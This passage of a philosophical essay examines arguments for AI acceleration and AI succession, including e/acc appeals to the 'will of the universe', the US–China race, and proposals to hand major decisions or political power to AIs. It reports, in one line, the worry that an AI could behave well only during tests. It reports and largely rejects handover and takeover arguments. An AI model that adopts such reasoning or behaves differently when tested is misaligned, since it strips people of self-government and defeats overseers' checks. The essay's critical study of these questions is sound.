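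Chinese suspicion of American calls to slow AI has some basis. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To Beijing, that looks like a request that China stay behind. An analyst in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) judged China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said in December that "development is paramount".

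How hard it is to escape the race depends on how dangerous both sides think AI is. Suppose that winning is worth 10 points to a country, losing is worth 0, and slowing down together is worth 6 to each. If anyone races, there is a probability p that both lose control of AI, which costs each of them 20 points. If both race and keep control, each has an even chance of winning. The expected scores for one country are:

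| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | −20p |
| Race | 10 − 30p | 5 − 25p |

If the rival races, racing is always the better reply. If the rival slows, racing is better only when 10 − 30p is more than 6, or p is below about 13%. At lower risks this is another prisoner's dilemma, and neither country would keep a deal. At higher risks, each would prefer to keep a deal as long as it trusted the other to do so, and the main difficulty is checking that the other complies. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why neither country would want to slow down alone, and why evidence about danger could change the politics even if the rivalry stayed just as intense.

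The race argument depends on the winner being able to control the AI it builds. If AI is going to take power from humans anyway, it matters much less which country builds it first, so the argument is of little use to people who expect that outcome.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

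*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer even though they can't slow it, and that the United States doesn't need to trust China to benefit. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get one that binds both sides.

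The Cold War gives some reason to think that rival countries could agree to slow AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972 without trusting each other. They could count each other's missile silos by satellite, however, and satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. A joint slowdown will remain difficult until countries have some way to check on each other's AI development, but that difficulty is not inevitable, because people can work on ways to check. A country that is ahead could also use part of its lead for extra testing without falling behind.

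### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

Suppose that ten companies would each prefer to pause, but only if at least eight of the others did too. All ten will pause if they all expect the others to, but none will if they all expect the others to race, and each will then have been right about the others. The technology and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other.

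Mistaken expectations can have the same effect. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. The work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

Drago thinks claiming inevitability is also a recruiting tactic. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and he cites reports that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and then had to raise its offer. An engineer with doubts about automation may be more willing to join a company like Mechanize if refusing seems pointless. In *There Is Only One Technology*, Miessler (2026) welcomes the idea of inevitability because it "takes the guilt and blame out of the conversation".

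Drago goes too far when he says that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. They might work to bring it about sooner, as Mechanize does. But an engineer who brings full automation forward by five years is responsible for those five years, even if automation would have come anyway.

Believing that AI development can be paused would not by itself give governments a way to inspect data centres, and a country that paused because it wrongly expected its rival to do the same could lose its lead. But if officials are sure that a pause is impossible, they have no reason to fund the inspection methods that would allow one.

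## Whether a natural or inevitable outcome is for that reason good

Suppose that evolution, physics or competition really does lead to AI succession. Many accelerationists go on to say that people should help it along. That advice depends on a moral premise that they rarely write out, the second in this list:

1. Evolution and physics lead towards greater intelligence, now in the form of AI.
2. People ought to help bring about whatever evolution and physics lead towards.
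3. So people ought to help AI advance, and ought not to slow it.

Evidence about fossils, molecules and markets bears on whether an outcome is natural or inevitable, but it can't show that the outcome is therefore good. That second claim is also hard to believe when stated outright. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks people have a duty to hasten this.

### Hume on "is" and "ought"

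In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described the missing step. He noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs, saying what is or is not so, and then suddenly begin to say what people ought to do. Hume wanted them to explain and justify the change, because an "ought" adds something not contained in the earlier statements.

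Facts still matter to what people should do. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, a passer-by should wade in, but only because people should save drowning children when they easily can. Almost everyone accepts that premise without argument, whereas the premise that people should assist evolution needs a defence.

Philosophers disagree about how much Hume had discovered. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, counts Jeremy Bentham among those who found a profound truth in the passage, and Thomas Reid among those who thought it true but not profound. Even if Hume's point is only modest, it is a problem for accelerationists. Premises only about energy and replication can't prove much about duty, just as premises that never mention Portugal can't prove much about Portugal.

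One of Hume's examples fits the dispute over AI well. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows until it overshadows and kills its parent. A person who murders a parent has the same relation to the victim, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that that relation can't be what makes the murder wrong.

Moravec's comparison of robots to children relies on a similar relation, since the machines come from humans and then outgrow them. By Hume's reasoning, this relation doesn't make it right or wrong for the machines to take over, so critics can't settle the matter by calling succession parricide. Hume traced moral judgements to human feelings of approval and disapproval, which leaves little room for a moral standard in the universe itself.

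### Spencer's ethics and Huxley's garden

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct, meaning conduct better adjusted to its ends. These ends are living a long and full life, raising children successfully, and finally achieving a peaceful society whose members help one another.

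Spencer's ideal was gentler than his reputation suggests, and he saw that it needed a further premise. He wrote that life-preserving conduct is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain. He did more to supply that premise than the *Notes* do, although critics often treat him as the prime example of someone who infers morality from nature.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected the inference from natural to good in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He accepted that evolution could explain where moral feelings came from, but argued that it explains immoral feelings equally well, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Huxley also thought the word "fittest" misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

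In the introduction, Huxley describes a walled garden on the Sussex downs. Outside the wall, weeds and gorse compete, and the plants that suit the conditions survive. Inside, the gardener prevents the competition and changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants. Without him, the weeds would take over again. Huxley thought that law and morality protect people in much the same way, and that societies make ethical progress by resisting the "cosmic process" of struggle.

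Huxley argued that gardeners' work can oppose nature even though gardeners are part of it. Nature ultimately produced both the Forth Bridge and the wind, he pointed out, and the wind still strains the bridge. A government that slowed AI would likewise be as much a product of evolution as the companies it restrained.

Huxley's garden shows that people can resist a natural process, but not what they should grow. He extended the comparison to English colonists in Tasmania, under an imaginary administrator who clears away native rivals, "whether men, beasts, or plants". As this example shows, the interests of whoever tends the garden may not be everyone's. Huxley did reject letting such a ruler breed people as gardeners breed plants, partly because he thought nobody was intelligent enough to choose which people to keep. Verdon makes a similar complaint about planners.

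Huxley also went too far if he meant that people should always do the opposite of what nature does. If the direction of evolution doesn't show what is right, it doesn't show what is wrong either. Cooperation also evolved, as he acknowledged in discussing bees and early human families.

### Moore's naturalistic fallacy

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore objected that Spencer spends two chapters showing that some conduct is more evolved and then writes as if he had shown it to be better. Moore admitted that Spencer was not the clearest example of this mistake, because he elsewhere makes pleasure the test of good conduct.

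Moore used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of treating "good" as another name for some natural property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains his main argument against this, the open-question argument. If "good" just meant "highly evolved", asking whether a highly evolved thing is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask the question and disagree about the answer.

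Hume's point is about inference, whereas Moore's is about what goodness is. *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy* (Dodd and Stern-Gillet, 2010) argues that philosophers have grown so familiar with these ideas that they blur them together. The difference matters if an accelerationist tries to repair the argument by adding the premise "whatever the universe favours is good, and people ought to promote what is good". This would satisfy Hume's demand for a stated step, but Moore would still ask whether the first half is a definition, which would only report how accelerationists use a word, or a claim about what has value, which would need an argument.

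Philosophers still disagree about Moore's argument. The most influential objection is that "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, yet chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so goodness might also turn out to be a natural property. Others reply that science could discover what water is because "water" refers to whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and that the meaning of "good" leaves no similar question for science to answer.

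Even if the objection succeeds, an accelerationist would still have to show that goodness is the property the universe tends towards. Energy use is an unpromising candidate for goodness, because a burning oil well turns a great deal of free energy into entropy and people consider that a disaster.

Moore thought evolution had some relevance to ethics. Someone could judge, on separate grounds, that evolution has brought improvement overall, but would have to say what counts as improvement and could not assume that each new step will be an improvement. Moore also accepted that evolution can help people work out what is possible and how to achieve it. People on both sides can use evidence about competition among AI systems for that purpose.

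### The "will of the universe"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* puts "will of the universe" in quotation marks, so Verdon presumably means a physical bias towards certain futures rather than a literal desire. But calling the bias a "will" makes it sound like an instruction. Without the metaphor, the advice is to do what is statistically likely. Even if the universe did have a will, people would need some reason to obey it besides its power.

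Moore had already criticised a similar proposal by the physicist John Tyndall, who recommended that people "conform to the laws of matter". Moore thought this replaced ethics with physics. It is also strange advice, because nobody can do otherwise, and a data centre obeys the laws of thermodynamics whether it is busy or idle.

A reader who commented on the *Notes* objected with a medical example. Your mother has cancer, and her doctor says he could treat her but it would be wrong to. He says the will of the universe is for her to die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things, and he spends the rest of the appointment explaining how soil processes nitrogen. The reader asks whether you find this persuasive.

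Everything the doctor says about nitrogen could be true. Cancer is also a good example because natural selection happens inside a tumour, favouring the cells that multiply fastest. A doctor who took evolution within the body as a moral guide would let the tumour grow. Huxley made much the same point in 1894 about people who defended letting the weak die because nature does so. To be consistent, he wrote, they would have to "rank medicine among the black arts".

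Verdon could answer that the doctor has misread the universe, which favours larger and smarter civilisations. Hospitals help civilisations grow, so the doctor should treat the mother. That answer is right, but the reason for it is bad, because it would not apply if she were old, poor and unlikely to contribute to growth. Most people think her life would still matter, so they are not using growth as their standard.

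Parts of the *Notes* avoid the fallacy. For example, the *Notes* say that clinging to the human form is counterproductive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". This is advice about how to achieve a goal and gives no reason to adopt that goal.

Another argument is that humans would not exist if earlier species had feared their successors. People are glad that their ancestors had descendants, but this doesn't show that every species should welcome whatever replaces it. Someone whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive without thinking that the war was good.

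### Whether resistance is futile

An accelerationist can give up the claim that the outcome is good and argue only that nobody can prevent it, so the rational choice is to cooperate. But if resistance achieves nothing, it follows at most that people shouldn't waste effort on it. They could do nothing instead of cooperating. Doctors who can't save a patient try to make the remaining months comfortable rather than hasten the death.

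Cooperation can make AI arrive sooner only if people can affect when it arrives, and Mechanize concedes that they can. Accelerationists have a fair point that a single company can speed up a discovery by making it first but usually can't delay it much by holding back. This point doesn't apply to governments that could restrain all the companies together.

People also say "futile" when they mean "unlikely to work", but an attempt that is unlikely to work can still be rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying to slow AI means losing 1 unit of whatever people value, and that success would prevent a loss of 100. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of success.

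Huxley's critics also worried about futility. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, a reply published in August 1893, feared that humanity "may get the worst of it" in a contest with the cosmos. Huxley accepted that conditions on Earth would eventually decline, and joked that another ice age would make his asparagus beds pointless. But he thought the effort was still worthwhile, because people working together could improve their conditions for longer than all of recorded history.

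A person who expects AI to take over might still join an AI company in the hope of improving the outcome. That can be sensible, but it assumes that the outcome is not yet settled. The same aim also gives them a reason to leave, or to support a slowdown, if that would improve the outcome more.

### Whether evolved values can judge evolution

Another possible answer is that evolution produced human values, so people have no independent basis for criticising evolution. But a thing need not serve whatever produced it. Evolution gave people sexual desire because desire led to children, but people who use contraception aren't making a mistake about biology. Evolution also gave people the ability to count, but they don't judge whether a sum is correct by whether the answer helps them reproduce.

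If an evolutionary origin gave values authority, the wish to slow AI would have as much authority as the wish to build it, because people on both sides have evolved brains. The argument supports neither side unless someone first decides which evolved values to trust.

A more sceptical version of the argument is harder to dismiss. People may care about humanity only because ancestors who protected their own kind left more descendants, which gives no reason to believe that humans really matter more than machines. This origin may be a good reason to examine the preference for humans carefully, but people's admiration for intelligence, growth and exploration probably has a similar history. A sceptic who rejects every value that has an evolutionary explanation therefore has no values left to justify acceleration.

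### Whether more intelligence is good in itself

Accelerationists' best answer is that intelligence is good in itself, and evolution just happens to produce it. This avoids the naturalistic fallacy, because it doesn't define goodness as whatever evolution favours. But it also gives up the appeal to nature, and with it any claim to be following the will of the universe. If the Earth cooled and evolution began to favour Huxley's lichens, a person who valued intelligence would have to resist evolution.

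Whether evolution and competition reliably produce intelligence is then a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. Tapeworms evolved to be simpler, and the agents that Pilgrim and colleagues charged for each token became much worse at arithmetic. A person who values intelligence should therefore support competition only where it produces intelligence.

The claim about value needs its own defence, because we can't work out from thermodynamics what would make an AI successor valuable. Moore tested such claims by imagining a universe that contained only the thing in question and asking whether it would be good. We can apply this test to one huge computer that solves ever harder puzzles in an otherwise empty universe, with nobody conscious to enjoy or use the answers. Some people may think this would still be valuable, but many will think something important is missing. The *Notes* mention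 carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, which suggests that Verdon cares about more than problem-solving.

Moore pointed out that if pleasure is what matters, a small amount of very happy life can be worth more than a large amount of life that is barely worth living. For example, a billion lives with 10 units of happiness each contain twice as much happiness as five billion lives with 1 unit each. If the quality of minds matters, an accelerationist has to show that faster growth will produce good minds as well as many minds.

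A valuable goal doesn't justify every way of reaching it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need. Someone could therefore agree that more intelligence would make the universe better and still deny that AI companies may put everyone at risk without their consent to produce it.

### The same mistake in defence of humans

People who want humans to stay in charge commit the same fallacy if they argue that humans should never change their bodies or give way to machines because the present human form is natural. The *Notes* compare attachment to that form with the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The comparison is fair if naturalness is their only reason.

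Hume distinguished three meanings of "natural", and none of them separates right from wrong. If "natural" means "not miraculous", then murder, kindness and AI are all natural. If it means "common", then great courage is as unnatural as great cruelty, because both are rare. If it means "not made by human design", then all deliberate actions, good and bad, are artificial.

Moore also pointed out that if "healthy" means "normal", then Shakespeare's talent was unhealthy, but that doesn't show it was bad. Spectacles and vaccines change what people's bodies would otherwise do, and few people object to them for that reason. A limit on AI or on changes to the human body therefore needs a better reason than that the present arrangement is natural or long-standing.

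Defenders of humanity have better reasons, which do not depend on whether humans arose naturally. Billions of people want to go on living, see their children grow up, and have some say in what happens to them. They have not agreed to hand these things over to AI companies or their machines.

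## Whether AI successors would be worth as much as humans

Many successionists agree that human lives matter, but think that AI succession need not be a loss. If machines were at least as conscious, happy and wise as people, the future could contain as much value as before, in different minds. On this view, a person who still prefers a human future is merely favouring their own kind.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

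At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Scott Alexander quotes this account from Business Insider in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives the same reply but dates the argument to a birthday party in 2013. Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue about this, writes in *Life 3.0* that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

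Most of what we know about Page's view comes from Musk or people close to him. Musk has often told the story, Isaacson wrote with his cooperation, and Musk has funded Tegmark's institute. Page does not seem to have published his own version.

Musk may have moved closer to Page's view since then. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (post reproduced by the philosopher Émile Torres in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Many readers thought Musk meant that machines should replace humans, though he did not say so.

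The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in the debate about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argues that equal suffering is equally bad whoever feels it, so ignoring an animal's pain because of its species is like ignoring a person's pain because of their race. Page extended the charge of speciesism to people who favour humans over machines.

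Part of the analogy holds. If an AI could suffer as much as a person, running it on silicon wouldn't justify tormenting it. But giving others' interests equal weight doesn't require letting them replace you. Alexander asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans was a racist. Someone can believe that all peoples are equal and still resist an invasion by one of them. Page's charge is therefore fair against people who would mistreat conscious machines, but not against people who only want humanity to survive.

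### Bernard Williams on loyalty to humanity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought critics misunderstood this preference. Humans matter more to other humans, which Williams thought was hardly surprising, and people can put humans first on that basis. They need not claim that humans matter more to the universe, which he argued has no point of view.

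Critics reply that "she's human" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams answered that few racists or sexists relied on race or sex alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such claims. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how clever they are.

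Williams admitted that, despite this difference, the preference could still be a prejudice. But he thought the critics' alternatives were no better founded. If someone said that machines should inherit the future because they are more intelligent, Williams would ask why intelligence is better in itself than, say, the variety of insects. If the answer is that humans value intelligence, the same reasoning supports preferring humanity, because humans value that too.

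A set of course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, objects that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either, because a person can decide from an ordinary human point of view that humans are not more important. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but largely accepts this. He says Williams had no real argument against someone who values reason and feeling but not humanity as such, except that this person's values have no firmer foundation than anyone else's. Williams's argument therefore permits loyalty to humanity but doesn't require it.

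The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes and on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and thinks we probably wouldn't mind much. Grau replies that people's everyday idea of a human being isn't the biologist's, and that the silicon half would still count as human. This answers Savulescu well, but it makes it harder to exclude an AI just because it is a machine. An AI that had lived among people for generations might come to count as one of us, though a newly trained one would not.

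Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed some of our peculiarities, or removed us. He doubted that people who value only intelligence and rationality could refuse to help them. Everyone else could answer with the question "Which side are you on?", which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes in a discussion of animal experiments. Williams compared this loyalty to humanity with the loyalty of a people defending its culture against a stronger one. He knew that such loyalties have also led to lies and violence.

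Williams pointed out that animals can't ask for justifications, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. But an AI could ask why its interests counted for less, and a conscious one would deserve a better answer than "because you aren't human". It might deserve protection from cruelty, and perhaps some legal rights, without being entitled to rule.

### AIs as humanity's children

Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton try to avoid choosing sides by treating machines as part of the human family. Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs either as offspring whose achievements they should celebrate or as something separate and horrifying. If AIs are our children, refusing to let them surpass us looks selfish.

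Adoption shows that parenthood doesn't require shared genes, but adoptive parents live with a child for years and pass on their language, habits and some of their values. Today's language models get a little of this, because they learn from human writing and companies train them to behave well. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes a researcher at a major AI company who thought it would be acceptable for humans to die out, since the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text. Libraries also preserve human text, but they would not make up for human extinction.

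Sutton's own research aims would weaken the resemblance. He wants machines to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human examples, and the better that worked, the less they would inherit from people.

Children also start out with human feelings, which make it much easier to teach them to care about others. An AI might lack these feelings or only imitate them. Even parents who love a violent son may call the police. Creating someone is a reason to take responsibility for them, but not to give them whatever they want.

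Older generations usually give up power because they grow frail and die. AI successors could take power from people in mid-life and from their human children. Even if AIs count as humanity's children, that alone would not justify favouring them over human children, just as a couple could not justify disinheriting three children in favour of a brilliant fourth merely by saying that the fourth was also theirs.

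Some philosophers ask whether replacement by the right kind of AI would be extinction at all. Sauchelli argues that the answer depends on what "we" refers to, and that we might not always count as extinct if only some AIs survived. For example, an AI that continued a particular person's memories and character would more plausibly be one of us than an AI that had only read about people. Few of the systems AI companies are building have any such link to a particular person.

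### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, doesn't think that just any AI should replace humans. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly prefer it, and not humanity, to determine the future path of life. In his essays he requires two traits:

- **Consciousness.** The successor must have experiences, and preferably richer and happier ones than humans can have.
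- **Autopoiesis.** Biologists use this word for a living thing's ability to keep producing itself. Faggella uses it for an open-ended capacity to develop new powers, as life went from cells to eyes to language.

Faggella calls the full range of such powers "potentia", a word from the philosopher Spinoza. The term is vague enough that Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, guesses it means "the spark of life". In the talk Samuel reports, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame further, people should consider letting it.

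This standard gives Faggella reasons to be cautious. An AI that felt nothing, or that stopped developing once it had met some trivial goal, would be unworthy, and anyone who wants a worthy successor should try to prevent an unworthy one. *AI After Us*, his 2026 conversation with Robert Wright, includes a segment on succession scenarios to avoid.

But a machine could have both traits and still be terrible. It could be conscious and miserable, or endlessly inventive and cruel to humans and other machines. Faggella could reply that minds far beyond ours may discover values better than kindness. If so, people couldn't tell those values from worse ones, so they couldn't judge whether the successor was worthy before handing it the future.

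### Whether a successor would feel anything

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society richer and more technologically advanced than any before it, in which nobody is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society if it led firms to replace human workers with whole artificial minds, and then to replace those minds with cheaper collections of programs that each do one job. If the whole minds were conscious but the programs were not, consciousness would disappear while output kept rising.

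Guillaume Verdon thinks unconscious "zombie" minds couldn't last because they would lose out in competition. His best argument would be that evolution produced consciousness in animals, so it is probably useful. But something can be useful to animals without being necessary for machines. Aircraft, for example, fly without flapping their wings as birds do. AlphaZero beats every human at Go, and few people think it feels anything. Verdon could say that general intelligence is different, but he would need to explain why it requires consciousness.

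Alexander says consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete humans would probably have it. Or, he says, it may come with only a few of the useful ways to process information. He says that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether an AI could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it makes some information available to all its parts at once, and a computer program could do that. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes and effects, and ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness whatever program they run. Asking the AI wouldn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing can describe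 feelings whether or not it has any.

Expected-value reasoning can favour succession even when it is uncertain whether the AI successors would be conscious. Suppose that an AI civilisation would be worth ten times as much as a human one if it were conscious, and nothing if it weren't. Replacing humanity would then have the higher expected value whenever the chance of consciousness was above 10%. If the AI civilisation would be worth a billion times as much, any chance above one in a billion would be enough. Many people will think that this result discredits the method, because following it would mean accepting an almost certain loss of everything that matters. There is also no need to gamble now if researchers may come to understand consciousness better.

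### What a successor should preserve

Faggella invited his audience to ask "the cosmic questions" instead of tying morality to human chromosomes. Samuel replies in Vox that value is always value to someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans. Her argument counts heavily against Bostrom's unconscious society, which would contain nobody for whom anything could be good or bad. It does not by itself favour humans over conscious AIs, because the AIs' lives could be valuable to the AIs themselves.

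Samuel doesn't want humanity to stay as it is. She points out that farming changed the shape of human jaws long before anyone thought of brain chips. She rejects the kind of humanism in which value lies only in fixed human traits, and wants a new one that people can use to judge which changes are worth making.

Alexander compares two possible futures. In one, machines spread through the galaxy, make art that humans couldn't understand, quarrel over politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could accept the first, and lists what he hopes Page and the accelerationists are thinking about:

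- **Consciousness.** Its permanent loss might be a total loss.
- **Individuality.** He would more readily accept a society of distinct minds than a single hive mind.
- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** Any ambitious AI would need physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. An AI built for one goal might have no use for it.

Alexander's list of qualities is more precise than "intelligence", and it shows how a very capable machine could still be a poor successor. The list also reflects a love of ideas, and a nurse or a grandmother might have put kindness first. Alexander thinks an AI with the right qualities won't appear by default, so accelerationists can't assume that whichever AI wins the race will have them.

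### Replacement without consent

Even with everything on this list, Alexander feels some resistance. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far ahead of ours. Alexander bets that even Page would say that if people found a clever way to defeat the aliens, they should use it.

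He thinks the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property, and that their plan to kill humanity would show they were less superior than they believed. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace humans by force.

This objection holds even if the machines' lives would be better than ours, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others. A successionist could reply that the AIs who never come to exist would lose far more, but nobody would exist to suffer that loss. Some philosophers think that adding happy lives makes the world better, but they can still agree that we may not kill people to make room for those lives.

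The objection is weaker against a slow and peaceful change. If people freely chose to have fewer children over several centuries, and the last of them died of old age, nobody would have killed them. That would be very different from a few companies making the choice for eight billion people. People who wanted to carry on would still need land, energy and some guarantee that the machines would leave them alone.

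### Changing humans instead of replacing them

Transhumanists want people to use technology to improve themselves, by living much longer, having better memories or connecting their brains to computers. Some hope eventually to upload their minds by running a copy of the brain's activity on a computer. Musk said he founded the brain-chip company Neuralink to help humans merge with AI. This approach seems to avoid the problem of consent, because each person could decide whether to change.

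In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that transhumanism would end the human species too. AI successionists want machines to displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island", while transhumanists want to become the new species themselves. Torres mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about merging with machines and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that it can be digitised.

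Torres distinguishes between the replacement view, which holds that posthumans should take over from humans, and the coexistence view, which holds that the two could live side by side. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible and expects unmodified humans to die out quickly, because they would be useless to posthumans and would use resources that posthumans wanted.

Torres is right that people who want coexistence need to explain what would protect those who stay as they are. But being useless to powerful people doesn't always lead to extinction. Many societies support people who can't work, and spend money on protecting pandas. Whether unchanged humans survived would depend on the posthumans' values and on whether those humans kept any legal or political power. The end of a species also isn't always a catastrophe for its members, because *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone dying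 if everyone chose to change and liked the result.

However, people might not stay free to choose. If enhanced workers got all the good jobs, everyone else would have to change or accept poverty. A biologist told Samuel that only a select group would make it through the transformation, and that AI would plan how to do it.

Merging might not keep humans in charge either. Alexander says that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He adds that surgeons could put guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. If he is right, people who hope to merge with AI need it not to outpace them, which is a reason to slow it.

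### Proposals for a deliberate handover

A different proposal keeps humans alive but lets AI make the most important decisions. Its supporters call this handoff or handover. In Bentham's Bulldog's *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger argues that humans should first check six things:

- The AIs have no hidden motives.
- They are good at moral philosophy and interested in finding the truth.
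- They can change their values in response to good arguments, and won't make their present ones permanent.
- They have stable, consistent preferences.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and immensely more intelligent than people before they take on most decisions.
- They have already made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that such AIs could be wiser, kinder and faster than politicians. He thinks humans would probably neglect conscious machines, as they now neglect wild animals, because most people don't try very hard to do what is right. He says AI advisers wouldn't be enough, since people would ignore the advice they least wanted to hear. He compares a human veto to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

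The conditions are sensible, but some would be hard to check. Hendrycks warns that an AI could behave well only during tests. Bentham's Bulldog says that in 500 years people will surely either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, but that doesn't much help people who must decide sooner. Philosophy also has no agreed answers to check an AI's work against.

How valuable an AI civilisation would be depends partly on population ethics. Suppose the choice is between 1,000 AIs with 5 units of welfare each and 100 people with 20 units each. The AIs have more total welfare, 5,000 units to 2,000. According to critical-level theories, though, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some minimum. If the minimum is 10 units, each AI's life counts as −5 and each person's as +10, so the totals are −5,000 for the AIs and +1,000 for the people. Bentham's Bulldog thinks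 disagreements like this are a reason to let better philosophers decide. But if two AIs disagreed, people would have no obvious way to tell which was right.

The comparison with chess also leaves out that people disagree about what a society should aim for, whereas both chess players know that the aim is checkmate. A patient may refuse treatment even though the doctor knows more about medicine, because it is the patient's life.

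Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives. But voters can remove a representative. He suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of space. He also proposes giving AIs political rights, so that they would gradually gain power through ordinary legal means. But "one person, one vote" stops working when a voter can be copied, because a company that ran nine billion copies of one model could outvote everyone on Earth.

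Bentham's Bulldog's argument from numbers is even less convincing. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, and concludes that a handover could benefit billions of beings for every person who lost a say. Even a one-in-a-million chance that those minds would exist and benefit would mean an expected billion beneficiaries for each human. But the same calculation would justify killing people as easily as taking away their votes, and he doesn't propose killing anyone.

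He does not support accelerating AI development itself. He thinks governments should regulate the creation of new AIs, much as they stop private companies from building nuclear bombs, and that an early handover should ideally be reversible. But reversing it would be difficult if the AIs controlled the courts and the police and wouldn't give them back.

### Self-government under a benevolent AI

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo objects that even a successful handover would end self-government. She argues that humans would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She asks what democracy would then mean, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the change. Alexander, despite his doubts about replacement, has since written that he would let a godlike and fully aligned AI arrange the world as it saw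 fit. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was aligned.

She also doubts that people would remain useful to one another. A world run by AI could provide food, medicine and entertainment, yet little in it might depend on people. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who set a world record for a computer-generated run through a Pokémon game by prompting Claude for a couple of days, though he had never run the game himself. He missed most of what people enjoy about earning a record.

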